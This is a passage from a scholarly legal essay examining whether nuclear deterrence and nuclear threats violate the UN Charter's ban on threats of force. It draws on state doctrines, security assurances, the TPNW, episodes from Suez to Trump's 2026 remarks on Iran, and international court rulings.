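Drummond's preferred definition of survival, the physical one, is hard to accept. A conventional invasion that ended in annexation would destroy a state even if most of its people lived, and an engineered disease might kill as many people as a nuclear war. Drummond reasons that most wars of self-defence endanger a government or its independence, so any wider definition would make the extreme case an ordinary one. But a state can suffer an armed attack, as Britain did in the Falklands, without any danger to its independence.

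A second difficulty is that British policy is deliberately vague. Drummond considers each possible use separately and treats one unlawful use as enough to make the threat unlawful, whereas paragraph 48 would require every use to be unnecessary or disproportionate. Drummond can answer that the Court left much less room for lawful use once it had considered humanitarian law.

The wording of paragraph 48 favours Britain, but Drummond's approach would have better effects, because a government's ambiguity would weaken its own legal position. Under the Court's test, a government can improve its legal position by acquiring more options. The *Joint Opinion* (2025), published by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, quotes the British government's June 2025 announcement that it would buy twelve American jets able to carry nuclear bombs. The government called this "the biggest strengthening of the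 UK's nuclear posture in a generation". If the jets carry smaller weapons than Britain's submarines do, they will add uses that might be proportionate. That would make British policy as a whole harder to condemn, even though Britain could do more with its nuclear weapons than before.

Cormier and Hood cite Drummond for the view that deterrence policies are never lawful. Drummond makes a narrower argument in the 2021 version, faulting British policy for refusing to rule out first use and for failing to exclude explosions that would harm neutral countries, and leaves open whether a policy without these features could be lawful. When a member of parliament asked in October 2019 for the government's view of the original article, a minister replied in one line that the policy was "fully compliant and compatible with our international legal obligations", without saying which part of the argument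 the government thought was wrong.

### A threat to nobody in particular

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) argue in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* that a threat must be communicated to one or more states that are the prospective victims of unlawful force. In their view, a state that keeps nuclear weapons to deter "States in general" is only taking precautions for its own security. A government that accepts this argument can defend such a posture without showing that the force it promises would be lawful. It would still make an unlawful threat if it told a particular state that it would use unlawful force, or if its acts clearly showed this.

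Cormier and Hood reach the same conclusion, though they view deterrence less favourably. They accept that deterrence policies contain explicit and credible promises to use nuclear weapons, but say most of these policies do not violate Article 2(4) because governments address them to the world at large and the article does not prohibit generic threats.

Their conclusion therefore depends entirely on the requirement of a specific target, which is not settled law. Hood and Cormier described the requirement as disputed in their first 2024 article. They noted that some non-nuclear states consider general deterrence doctrines illegal, and concluded only that the lack of consensus made it difficult to call such doctrines prohibited. Without the requirement, few postures would comply with the ban. In their second article, Hood and Cormier write that many would probably fail the self-defence test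 if they had specific targets, and cite China's promise of "unendurable damage" as an example of disproportionate language.

India is the only country whose standing doctrine Hood and Cormier judge unlawful. Its 2003 doctrine promises nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, and says this retaliation "will be massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage". The doctrine does not name an enemy, but Jain and Seth (2019), in *India’s nuclear force doctrine*, read it as a specific threat to Pakistan. Hood and Cormier explain that Jain and Seth base this reading on statements by the two foreign ministries and on the long, low-level conflict between the countries.

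Once India's doctrine has a target, its wording makes the threat harder to justify as self-defence. Self-defence permits the force needed to stop an attack, but the doctrine calls for retaliation that causes more damage than the enemy could bear. The 1999 draft promised "punitive" retaliation. This was later changed to "massive", which Joy Mitra, an analyst of Indian nuclear policy, says showed a wish to deter any nuclear use by India's adversaries. Neither word describes a response limited to defence. Jain and Seth conclude that the threat "may be unlawful" because the force would be disproportionate, while Hood and Cormier call it unlawful.

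India has been careful about when it would use nuclear weapons but not about how much force it promises. Britain says little about either. By these scholars' reasoning, India, which published more, broke the law and Britain did not.

The reasoning about Pakistan is sound, but it applies beyond India. Indian leaders have also worried about China, and a doctrine with two likely targets is no more general than a doctrine with one. Britain's 2025 defence review described Russia as an immediate and pressing threat. Russia's 2024 doctrine aims its deterrent at states and alliances that regard Russia as a potential adversary and have nuclear weapons or strong conventional forces, a description that fits NATO. American officials wrote in their 2022 review that a North Korean nuclear attack would "result in the end of that regime". They named the target, though they did not say that they would use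 nuclear weapons against it.

Cormier and Hood allow for an exception when a government develops its policy in response to concerns about a specific state. Most nuclear-armed states developed their policies this way, so the exception could cover most of the postures the rule is supposed to protect. Cormier and Hood also infer a target from context elsewhere. They concluded that Putin's February 2022 warning to "any potential aggressor" was aimed at NATO, because he plainly wanted to keep its members out of Ukraine.

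Negative security assurances make the targets even easier to identify. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and never to threaten states that do not have them, so its threat of retaliation can apply only to the eight other nuclear-armed states. Each such promise supports the claim that a posture is defensive but makes it harder to argue that the posture is directed at no particular state.

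The purpose of requiring a target also counts against the argument. A message cannot coerce if it is directed at nobody, so there is good reason to exclude vague boasts and the mere possession of weapons. But a sign on a fence saying that intruders will be shot threatens anyone thinking of climbing over, although it names nobody. A deterrent posture similarly threatens any state considering an attack, and governments spend a great deal of money to make sure those states know about it.

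Britain and others sometimes point out that since 1994 their missiles have not been aimed at any country in normal conditions. This reduces the danger of an accidental launch but does little to show that their postures are lawful. Crews can load new coordinates, and the target in the legal sense is the government that receives the deterrent message, wherever the missiles are aimed.

If only threats against a specific state were unlawful, a government could lawfully announce that it would destroy the capital of any state that shelled its border posts, but would break the law by saying the same thing to one neighbour. The general announcement threatens more states and is no more defensive. The argument for this distinction is more persuasive for weapons that a state keeps against dangers nobody can yet identify, which is how Britain and France largely explained their arsenals after the Cold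 War. It is not convincing when the government and its rivals agree on whom it wants to deter, and the government says so in its published reviews.

### A remote contingency

The argument from remoteness assumes that a threat must be imminent to fall under the ban. Nuclear use would come at the end of a long chain of events, and governments work hard to stop that chain from starting. Britain says its submarine on patrol normally needs several days' notice to fire. On this view, a nuclear posture describes what a state might do in an emergency nobody expects, and is only a latent danger until that emergency approaches.

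This confuses the likelihood of the emergency with the likelihood of the response. On the better reading, imminence depends on whether force would follow promptly once the condition was met. A successful threat can even make its own condition unlikely to be met. Suppose a powerful state tells a smaller neighbour, "If you ever leave our alliance, we will destroy you," and the neighbour gives up any thought of leaving. Its departure is now very unlikely, but nobody would call the threat lawful for that reason.

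Remoteness also changes with events. When India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025, nuclear use became less remote, although neither country had changed its doctrine. If remoteness were the test, a state's unchanged doctrine could become illegal because a neighbour had mobilised, just when the state most needed to defend itself. Nuclear-armed states would not want that result. They also have to convince rivals that a nuclear response is certain enough to fear, which makes it difficult to argue legally that the response is too speculative to count as a threat.

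### Decades of acceptance

Britain has based its legal case on the behaviour of other governments as well as on the text of the Charter. According to Trident Ploughshares' *A 2012 Summary of the United Kingdom’s Position* (2012), Britain argues that a number of states have long based their self-defence on deterrence, believing it legitimate, and that state practice and other states' failure to object are a source of law. More than thirty allies of the United States also rely on its nuclear protection, so the practice extends well beyond the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

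Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, judges interpreting a treaty take account of how states have applied it, provided that their conduct establishes an agreement among the parties about its meaning. Nuclear-armed states can therefore rely on the long history of deterrence only if there is evidence that UN members in general agree that deterrence is compatible with Article 2(4).

Non-nuclear states have not agreed to exempt nuclear deterrence from the ban on threats. Cormier and Hood (2024) note in *Breaking the impasse* that these states have tried to outlaw nuclear threats for more than half a century. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans such threats. A government that tolerates a rival's arsenal because it is powerless to remove it has not thereby accepted a legal rule permitting nuclear threats. And if the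 ban on threats is peremptory, as the delegates of 1964 thought, a group of powerful states cannot exempt itself by ignoring the ban for long enough.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg make a more modest claim, which survives these objections. They say only that no general practice, accepted as law, equates deterrence with communicating a threat, not that all states have approved of deterrence. This is true, and it is a good answer to the argument that customary law specifically forbids deterrence. But Article 2(4) already bans threats of unlawful force, and states do not have to agree on a new rule for each weapon or policy. Where they disagree about how the existing rule applies, lawyers still have to interpret it.

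Casey-Maslen's *The status of nuclear deterrence under international law* argues that deterrence is not illegal but is losing legitimacy, partly because of the TPNW. This is a fair description of how governments behave, but it is too general as a statement of law, because deterrence is a strategy that can involve lawful or unlawful threats. Long practice helps explain why no court has condemned the strategy as a whole, but it does not show that a promise of massive retaliation against cities is lawful.

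### The B-52 flight over South Korea

A posture can become a much more specific threat when a state uses part of it to send a signal. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 6 January 2016. Four days later the United States flew a B-52 bomber, a type that can carry nuclear weapons, over South Korea with a fighter on either side. The United States said its activities were "in response to recent provocative action by North Korea".

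Cormier and Hood conclude that the flight violated Article 2(4). The statement identified the target, the bomber showed that the United States could carry out an attack, and the timing linked the display to the nuclear test. In their view, North Korea had serious reason to believe the United States was considering using nuclear weapons if the tests continued. They add that the United States could not claim to be defending South Korea, because a nuclear test, however worrying, was neither an armed attack nor evidence that one was imminent.

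They are right that the flight had an obvious audience, but it is less clear what the United States was threatening to do, and under what conditions. On their reading, the message was roughly "If you go on testing, we may use nuclear weapons against you." That threat would be unlawful whatever the size of the weapon, because testing does not give another state a right to use force. But the flight could also have meant "If you attack South Korea, we will defend it," with the bomber showing how. American commanders presented such flights as proof of their commitment to allies, which fits the second reading.

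The difference matters under the standard that Cormier and Hood set out. They accept that a threat can satisfy the first condition of self-defence if a state makes clear that it will use its weapons only after a future armed attack, so North Korea did not have to be attacking anyone on 10 January for such a threat to be lawful. But the American statement mentioned the North Korean test and did not mention an attack. Because the United States sent a bomber in response to the test and left North Korea to infer the condition, it has a weak claim to the more favourable interpretation. Cormier and Hood's verdict is therefore reasonable, though less certain than they suggest.

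It also contrasts oddly with their view of standing postures. They treat the flight of one aircraft, which may have carried no nuclear weapons, as unlawful, but not the policy and arsenal that made the aircraft frightening. The distinction makes some sense, because a flight near a border during a crisis puts immediate pressure on one government and can be mistaken for the start of an attack. A posture that has hardly changed for years leaves governments more time to think and fewer occasions for error.

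North Korea already had reason to think that American nuclear weapons might concern it. The flight connected those weapons to something North Korea had just done, and that connection is a better ground for condemning the flight than the fact that it had a named target. If Washington had said that it would respond only to an attack on South Korea, the target would have been just as specific, but the case against the flight would have been much weaker. The United States would still have had to show that such an attack could justify nuclear force.

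## How have states answered nuclear threats?

Governments that feel vulnerable to nuclear weapons have seldom relied on Article 2(4) alone. Since the 1960s they have asked nuclear-armed states for promises specifically about nuclear weapons. When threatened anyway, they have protested, gone to the UN, or made threats of their own.

### The promises of 1995

In the spring of 1995 the members of the NPT had to decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or permanently. Many non-nuclear states were wary of a permanent extension because the five recognised nuclear powers had made little progress towards disarmament. Hood and Cormier explain that each of the five issued a negative security assurance to win them over. China promised never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. The United States, Russia, Britain and France promised only not to use them,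 leaving out threats. They also kept an exception for a non-nuclear state that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state.

The Security Council welcomed these promises on 11 April 1995 in resolution 984. It also recognised that non-nuclear members of the NPT had a legitimate interest in knowing that the Council, and above all its permanent members, would act immediately if they suffered nuclear aggression or faced a threat of it. But the permanent members are also the states most able to make such a threat, and any of them could veto the response.

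Lawyers still disagree about whether the 1995 promises are binding. The Council's resolution could not make them binding because the Council did not act under Chapter VII. Hood and Cormier report that the United States and France resisted the idea of binding promises at the time. The NPT conference also recommended further steps, possibly including a binding treaty, which would have been unnecessary if the promises were already binding. But the promises read like undertakings, and the non-nuclear states gave up something valuable when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely. Some lawyers invoke estoppel, the principle that a party cannot go back on its word once others have relied on it to their detriment.

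That argument is appealing, but it is hard to claim reliance on a binding promise when the government making it was denying that it was binding. The argument also doesn't cover threats, which four of the five had not promised to give up. Britain and the United States extended their promises to threats only later, and with conditions.

### Zones and the Budapest Memorandum

Regional treaties have produced firmer commitments. Latin America and the Caribbean became a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a 1967 treaty, and the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia followed between 1985 and 2006. The members of each zone give up nuclear weapons, and the five NPT nuclear powers can join a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. A government that ratifies the protocol has joined a treaty, so its intent to be bound is clear.

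All five powers have ratified the protocol for Latin America. The United States has signed but not ratified those for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. By 2024 none of the five had signed the one for Southeast Asia, partly because the zone includes its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, where foreign navies sail. In *The Inadmissibility of Nuclear Threats*, the American lawyer John Burroughs (2024) calls the ratifications "far from complete" and some heavily qualified. When the United States ratified the Latin American protocol in 1971, for example, it declared that a zone member which made an armed attack with the help of a nuclear-armed state would be violating its own obligations under the treaty.

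A larger weakness is that nuclear-weapon-free zones cover most of the southern hemisphere but not places like Ukraine, Korea and Iran, where nuclear-armed states have made most of their recent threats.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and agreed to give them up and join the NPT. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994. They reaffirmed their duty to refrain from the threat or use of force against Ukraine's territorial integrity or political independence. A separate paragraph on nuclear weapons ruled out their use against Ukraine, with the same exception as in the 1995 assurances, but did not mention threats to use them. The three states also agreed to seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression or a threat of it, and to consult if questions arose about their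 commitments.

The memorandum therefore rules out nuclear threats against Ukraine only through its general paragraph on force, which repeats what the Charter already required. Its value was mainly political, because three powerful states had applied the rule to Ukraine by name in return for Ukraine giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory. They did not promise to fight for Ukraine. American officials have described the assurances as political commitments, while Ukraine has treated them as legal ones. Russia broke the general paragraph when it seized Crimea in 2014, and could then veto the Security Council action that the memorandum had offered as a remedy.

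### A ban in all circumstances

Non-nuclear states made their strongest response in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Under Article 1(1)(d), each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The first draft, in May 2017, banned use but not threats. Some negotiators thought that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already covered threats, but others wanted to name them because deterrence depends on them, and the final text does so.

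The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) departs from the symmetry rule, under which a threat is lawful if carrying it out would be lawful. The treaty bans its parties from making any nuclear threat, even to save themselves from destruction.

No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so its ban on threatening to use them, in Article 1(1)(d), binds only states that have none. The next clause, which forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, has more practical effect. An American ally that joined could no longer ask the United States to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf, which helps to explain why no NATO member has joined.

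The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose parties include nuclear-armed states such as the United States, Russia, Britain and France. In an October 2018 general comment on the right to life, the Committee wrote that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction, and of nuclear weapons in particular, "is incompatible with respect for the right to life" and might amount to an international crime.

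General comments carry weight in interpreting the Covenant but do not bind its parties. The Committee's view on using nuclear weapons is easier to defend than its view on threatening to use them, since a successful threat kills nobody. Arguably, though, a state endangers lives by making a threat it might have to carry out. Burroughs treats the comment and the TPNW together as signs that the law is moving towards a general principle against threatening prohibited acts. The two documents are good evidence of what most states and many experts believe, but much weaker evidence that nuclear-armed states have accepted such a rule.

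### Suez and Cuba

Governments reacted to the nuclear threats of the early Cold War with little reference to law. On 5 November 1956, British and French troops were landing in Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal, and Israel had already invaded. That day the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, asking what position Britain would be in if a stronger state attacked it with rockets. He told Israel that its existence as a state was in question. Hood and Cormier class these messages as a specific nuclear threat, although Bulganin did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

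General Alfred Gruenther, the American commander of NATO's forces, replied publicly that the Soviet Union would be destroyed if it attacked with rockets. Britain and France stopped fighting on 6 November, mainly because the United States refused to support the pound. The UN General Assembly, which was dealing with the invasion of Egypt and the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising, did not condemn Bulganin's letters.

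The United States made the clearest nuclear threat in the Cuban crisis of October 1962. President John F. Kennedy announced that it would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". A nuclear attack is a ground for self-defence, but the promise of full retaliation raises the same problem as India's doctrine, which is that the response could be excessive. Governments at the UN argued far more about the Soviet missiles and the American blockade than about Kennedy's threat.

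The most lasting reaction came from Latin America. Brazil proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the region that autumn, and the crisis helped persuade its neighbours. Their negotiations led to the treaty of 1967 and to the first protocol in which nuclear powers pledged neither to use nuclear weapons nor to threaten to use them.

### Russia's threats since 2022

When President Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he warned that Russia would respond at once to any outside interference, with consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. On 21 September, as Russia prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, he promised to use every available weapon to protect Russian territory and said that this was "not a bluff". According to Burroughs, Russian officials raised the possibility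 of nuclear use many other times over the next two years.

Putin's threat of 24 February to use force if other states intervened to help Ukraine is one of the easier ones to judge. Ukraine was the victim of an armed attack, so Article 51 allowed other states to help it, and Russia could not lawfully respond with force of any kind. The threat would therefore have been unlawful even if Putin had been thinking only of conventional missiles. Burroughs also considers it beyond doubt that Putin made a threat in the legal sense, because he made a specific and credible demand in the middle of a war.

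Few governments that object to nuclear threats call them unlawful. In its resolution of 2 March 2022, the UN General Assembly described Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a violation of Article 2(4). It also condemned Russia's decision to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces, but did not call that decision an unlawful threat.

The parties to the TPNW were more direct about the law, but they did not name Russia. The Vienna Declaration, adopted at their first meeting in June 2022, called any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "a violation of international law" and condemned "any and all nuclear threats", explicit or implicit and whatever the circumstances. The parties repeated this condemnation at their second meeting in late 2023. Leaving Russia unnamed was consistent with a declaration aimed at every nuclear-armed state, though it also spared Russia some embarrassment.

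China, which was on good terms with Moscow, also criticized nuclear threats. In November 2022 its president, Xi Jinping, told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that the international community should oppose the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons. The statement required little of China, which had already promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but Xi made it to a Western leader while Russia was at war.

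Less than two weeks later the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of major economies, met in Bali and declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." All six nuclear-armed members, including Russia, accepted the sentence. The G20 repeated it in New Delhi in September 2023, although it had softened its language about the war.

Burroughs asks whether the G20 leaders' word "inadmissible" is a legal judgement or only a moral and political one. The context favours a legal reading, since in the same paragraph the leaders call for governments to uphold international law, the Charter and humanitarian law. But they did not write "unlawful", and the G20 has no power to make law. None of the six nuclear-armed members gave up its doctrine afterwards, and in 2024 Russia widened its own. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of *opinio juris*. The leaders probably agreed to it because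 each government could apply it to its rivals' threats and not to its own deterrent.

The Group of Seven (G7), which includes the United States, Britain and France, used narrower wording. On 24 February 2024, its leaders applied the word inadmissible only to "threats by Russia of nuclear weapon use" in its war of aggression against Ukraine.

Western governments also answered Russia with warnings. In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia if it used nuclear weapons, without saying what they would be. Burroughs finds it encouraging that NATO states mostly refrained from public nuclear threats in return. Their restraint was a marked change from Gruenther's reply in 1956.

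### Are all nuclear threats wrong, or only aggressive ones?

The G7 and the parties to the TPNW both condemned Russia's conduct, but for different reasons. The G7 thought Russia had misused a kind of threat that other states could make responsibly. On 3 January 2022, seven weeks before the invasion, Russia and the other four NPT nuclear powers had jointly stated that nuclear weapons "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", so Russia's critics could hold it to that standard. The parties to the TPNW rejected the standard itself because it accepted nuclear deterrence.

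The European Leadership Network's *The inadmissibility of nuclear threats within the NPT regime* (2023), a policy brief funded by Norway, urged NPT members to seek agreement on whether defensive nuclear threats can be distinguished from aggressive ones, and suggested that the General Assembly might ask the International Court of Justice for a new advisory opinion. It also recommended that NPT members declare all nuclear threats inadmissible. These recommendations are in tension, because a state that rejects all nuclear threats does not need to distinguish between them.

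Putin presented even his February warning as defensive, directing it at people who might "create threats for our country". The distinction between defensive threats and other threats remains useful despite such false descriptions, because the symmetry rule provides a way to test them. Putin's threat fails the test because nobody had attacked Russia. A promise to answer a nuclear attack passes at least the first part.

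The threatened force must also be necessary and proportionate, and Burroughs thinks few if any first uses of nuclear weapons would qualify. He thinks nuclear use would typically violate humanitarian law as well. He therefore concludes that both aggressive and defensive nuclear threats are generally unlawful, though he accepts that the two differ.

Part of this conclusion depends on whether it is unlawful to threaten a breach of humanitarian law. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that it is, but cited no authority. In 2001 the International Law Commission noted that some rules specifically prohibit threats, which suggests that others do not. Humanitarian law expressly bans a few threats, and these bans could be exceptions or examples of a wider principle that nobody may threaten to do what the law forbids.

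Burroughs prefers the second reading and supports it with a thought experiment. The Genocide Convention prohibits incitement, conspiracy and attempts to commit genocide, but not threats, yet most people will say that a specific and credible threat of genocide would be unlawful. That is a strong reason to want the wider principle, but the votes of the fourteen judges in 1996 are better evidence that the law already contains it.

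There is still a practical argument for condemning every nuclear threat. Other governments could object without first deciding who the aggressor was, which they may not have time to do in a crisis. But they would have to condemn a country facing annihilation in the same words as the country threatening it, and states that depend on nuclear protection will not accept that. The G7's approach preserves the moral difference between the two, but it leaves nuclear-armed states to judge their own threats.

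### Trump's remarks on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. On 7 April, with the war lasting longer than he had hoped, President Donald Trump wrote on social media, "A whole civilization will die tonight". At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he asked whether to make a deal that would let Iran rebuild, or to "annihilate the Islamic Republic and do it quickly", according to ABC News' *Trump in United Nations speech says 'big decision' ahead* (2026). He then asked whether to drive the Iranians into hell, leaving them "no hope of future greatness or generations".

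In a speech at the UN, Trump warned, in a pair of questions, that he could "annihilate" Iran if it did not agree to end the war (Slattery and Pamuk, 2026, *Trump warns in UN speech he could 'annihilate' Iran without peace deal*, Reuters). He also predicted a deal after the American elections in November, and said later that day that his envoys had held a productive meeting with mediators.

Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Politico that talk of annihilating a country was "clearly a massive violation of the whole principle of the U.N." Norway is a NATO member and relies on American nuclear protection, so the criticism came from an ally. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, spoke at the UN the next day. According to NPR's *Iran's president gives a rare wartime speech at the U.N* (2026), he held up a portrait of Khamenei and photographs of children who he said had died when the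 United States bombed a school. Iran then sent the UN Secretary-General a letter complaining about what *Iran condemns Trump’s ‘hateful and disgusting’ threats in UN complaint* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, called explicit threats.

Some experts understood Trump to mean nuclear weapons. In *An Increasingly Desperate Trump Threatens Iran's Annihilation*, the American security analyst Joseph Cirincione (2026) argued that only nuclear weapons could kill 92 million people quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *President Trump's Implied Threat of Nuclear Annihilation Increases Global Risks* that such remarks make other countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons for protection.

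On balance, Trump's speech contained an explicit threat of enormous force and, at most, an implicit threat of nuclear force. He named no weapon, and "the Islamic Republic" can mean Iran's system of government as well as the country, though his reference to future generations is hard to reconcile with a plan merely to replace a government. Around the end of August he had ridiculed the idea of a nuclear attack on a country he considered already beaten, calling it "a stupid question", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026) quotes him dismissing the idea again in October: "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." But in the next sentence he called the United States "the greatest nuclear power in the world".

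Whether Trump meant nuclear weapons makes little difference under Article 2(4). Another country's refusal to sign a peace deal does not give a state legal grounds to use force. Even if the United States had been fighting in lawful self-defence, which Iran denied, destroying a nation would go far beyond what defence requires. Trump's 2017 threat to the same assembly was also excessive, but he made it conditional on self-defence, saying the United States would "totally destroy North Korea" if forced to defend itself or its allies.

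Trump's defenders have a better argument about credibility, since ABC News counted at least eight times during the war when he had backed away from large threats. But American forces had already been bombing Iran for months, so an Iranian official could not safely assume that a ninth threat would be empty.

Cirincione cited Article 2 of the Charter, but he also wrote that a threat of genocide is in itself a war crime. That claim goes too far, because the Genocide Convention does not mention threats. A sounder argument is that humanitarian law bans threats meant mainly to terrorise civilians, although a prosecutor would have to prove that this was Trump's main purpose.

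Iran also shows that a negative security assurance may offer little protection to the state that most needs it. Iran belongs to the NPT and has no nuclear weapons, but the 2018 and 2022 versions of the American assurance cover only states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, so the United States could say that the assurance did not apply to Iran.

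### The conferences of 2026

The same dispute had already prevented agreement at that year's main conference on nuclear weapons. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from late April to 22 May for the review of the NPT held roughly every five years. The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, concluded that they would not agree on a final document and never put the draft to a decision. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the main obstacle as paragraph 15 of the draft, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the American delegation insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

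This was the third NPT review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States had objected to plans for a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The European Leadership Network had hoped that the NPT's members would adopt the G20's sentence on nuclear threats, but without an agreed document they did not. Because a final document needs consensus, a state that has made or received a recent threat can block any collective statement about it.

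The parties to the TPNW, none of which is nuclear-armed, found agreement easier. Their first review conference ended in New York on 4 December, and Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

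UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced plans in *Nuclear threats are inadmissible* (2026) to present at a side event preliminary results from a project on how states react to nuclear threats. Such work could help show whether governments object to a threat because of its content or because of who makes it.

In their declaration, the governments expressed alarm at the growing reliance on deterrence and called on all other states to join the treaty. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, quotes their attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". In Vienna four years earlier, they had said that nuclear threats were unlawful. Calling deterrence a fallacy adds the claim that it does not provide the security its supporters expect, which nuclear-armed states reject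 even more firmly than the legal claim.

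## How often has the ban been enforced?

Since 1945, international judges have held only one state, Suriname, responsible for an unlawful threat of force. Suriname made the threat with two patrol boats and paid no compensation for it. Peters observed during the Ukraine crisis that courts had otherwise almost never applied the ban. UN bodies have condemned a few more threats than judges have, but have rarely taken further action.

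### From Corfu to the Caribbean

The International Court of Justice had its first chance to define a threat of force in Britain's dispute with Albania over the Corfu Channel. In October 1946, Britain sent warships through the channel with their crews at action stations. Two of the ships struck mines, and more than forty sailors died. Three weeks later, the British navy returned with a large covering force and swept the channel for mines in Albanian waters without Albania's consent.

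In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions, and later ordered it to pay about £844,000. It also held that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, but granted Albania only a declaration saying so. The Court did not accept that the British fleet had come to put political pressure on Albania. It did not mention Article 2(4). Its reasoning suggests that a state may display force to protect a right it already has, such as passage through an international strait, but the Court did not state this as a rule.

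In 1986 the Court decided a stronger complaint, brought by Nicaragua against the United States. American forces had repeatedly held exercises with Honduras near the Nicaraguan border while the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua said the exercises were meant to intimidate it into accepting American political demands. The Court said it was "not satisfied" that the exercises, "in the circumstances in which they were held", had breached the ban. It did not say which circumstances mattered. It also wrote that arming and training the contras involved "the threat or use of force", without saying which of the two.

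Nicaragua won on most other points, including the mining of its harbours, and the Court ordered the United States to pay reparations. The United States, which had withdrawn from the case, refused to pay and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991. A ruling that the exercises were an unlawful threat would have clarified the law, but it probably would not have brought Nicaragua any more money.

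The one successful claim concerned an oil rig. In June 2000 a Canadian company was preparing to drill under a licence from Guyana, in waters that Suriname also claimed. The crews of two Surinamese patrol boats ordered the rig to leave within twelve hours or "the consequences will be yours", and it left. Suriname later argued that this was ordinary law enforcement, and one of its officers testified that he would not have used force if the rig had stayed. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal found that the order was an explicit threat, closer to military action than to policing, and that it violated the UN Charter.

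The tribunal refused Guyana's requests for compensation and for an order against further threats. Its award settled the maritime boundary and gave Guyana undisputed access to the site, so an order would have added little. But without an award of compensation, Suriname paid nothing for having stopped the drilling for seven years.

Guyana could bring the case only because both countries belonged to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires its members to accept binding settlement of many maritime disputes. No comparable treaty covers threats on land. Peters pointed out in February 2022 that nobody could take Russia to an international court for violating the Charter.

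Nicaragua tried again in 2013, against Colombia. The International Court of Justice had awarded Nicaragua a large area of the Caribbean the year before, but Colombia rejected the judgment and continued to patrol there. Nicaragua claimed that the patrols amounted to a threat of force. In 2016 the Court unanimously dismissed that part of the case because the two countries had no dispute about threats when Nicaragua filed the case. Nicaragua's president and naval commander had said in public that the waters were calm. The Court heard the rest of the case, and in 2022 it told Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan fishing and research. A government that plays down a threat to avoid alarm, as Zelensky did in early 2022, may therefore weaken any later legal claim.

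Judges have also avoided the question when another complaint was easier to decide. Costa Rica argued that Nicaragua's president had threatened to use the army in a border area both countries claimed. In 2015 the Court saw no need to rule on this, because it had already found that Nicaragua's conduct there violated Costa Rica's sovereignty. Kleczkowska lists six other cases involving threats of force that the Court never examined, including Bosnia's case against Yugoslavia and a Libyan case against the United States that the parties agreed to drop in 2003.

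### The Marshall Islands

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. The Court dismissed all three on 5 October 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

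The Court said a dispute exists only if the state being sued was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the other state positively opposed its views. Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority thought this statement was too general because it did not specify what any one state had done wrong. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the President, Ronny Abraham, decided the case with his casting vote.

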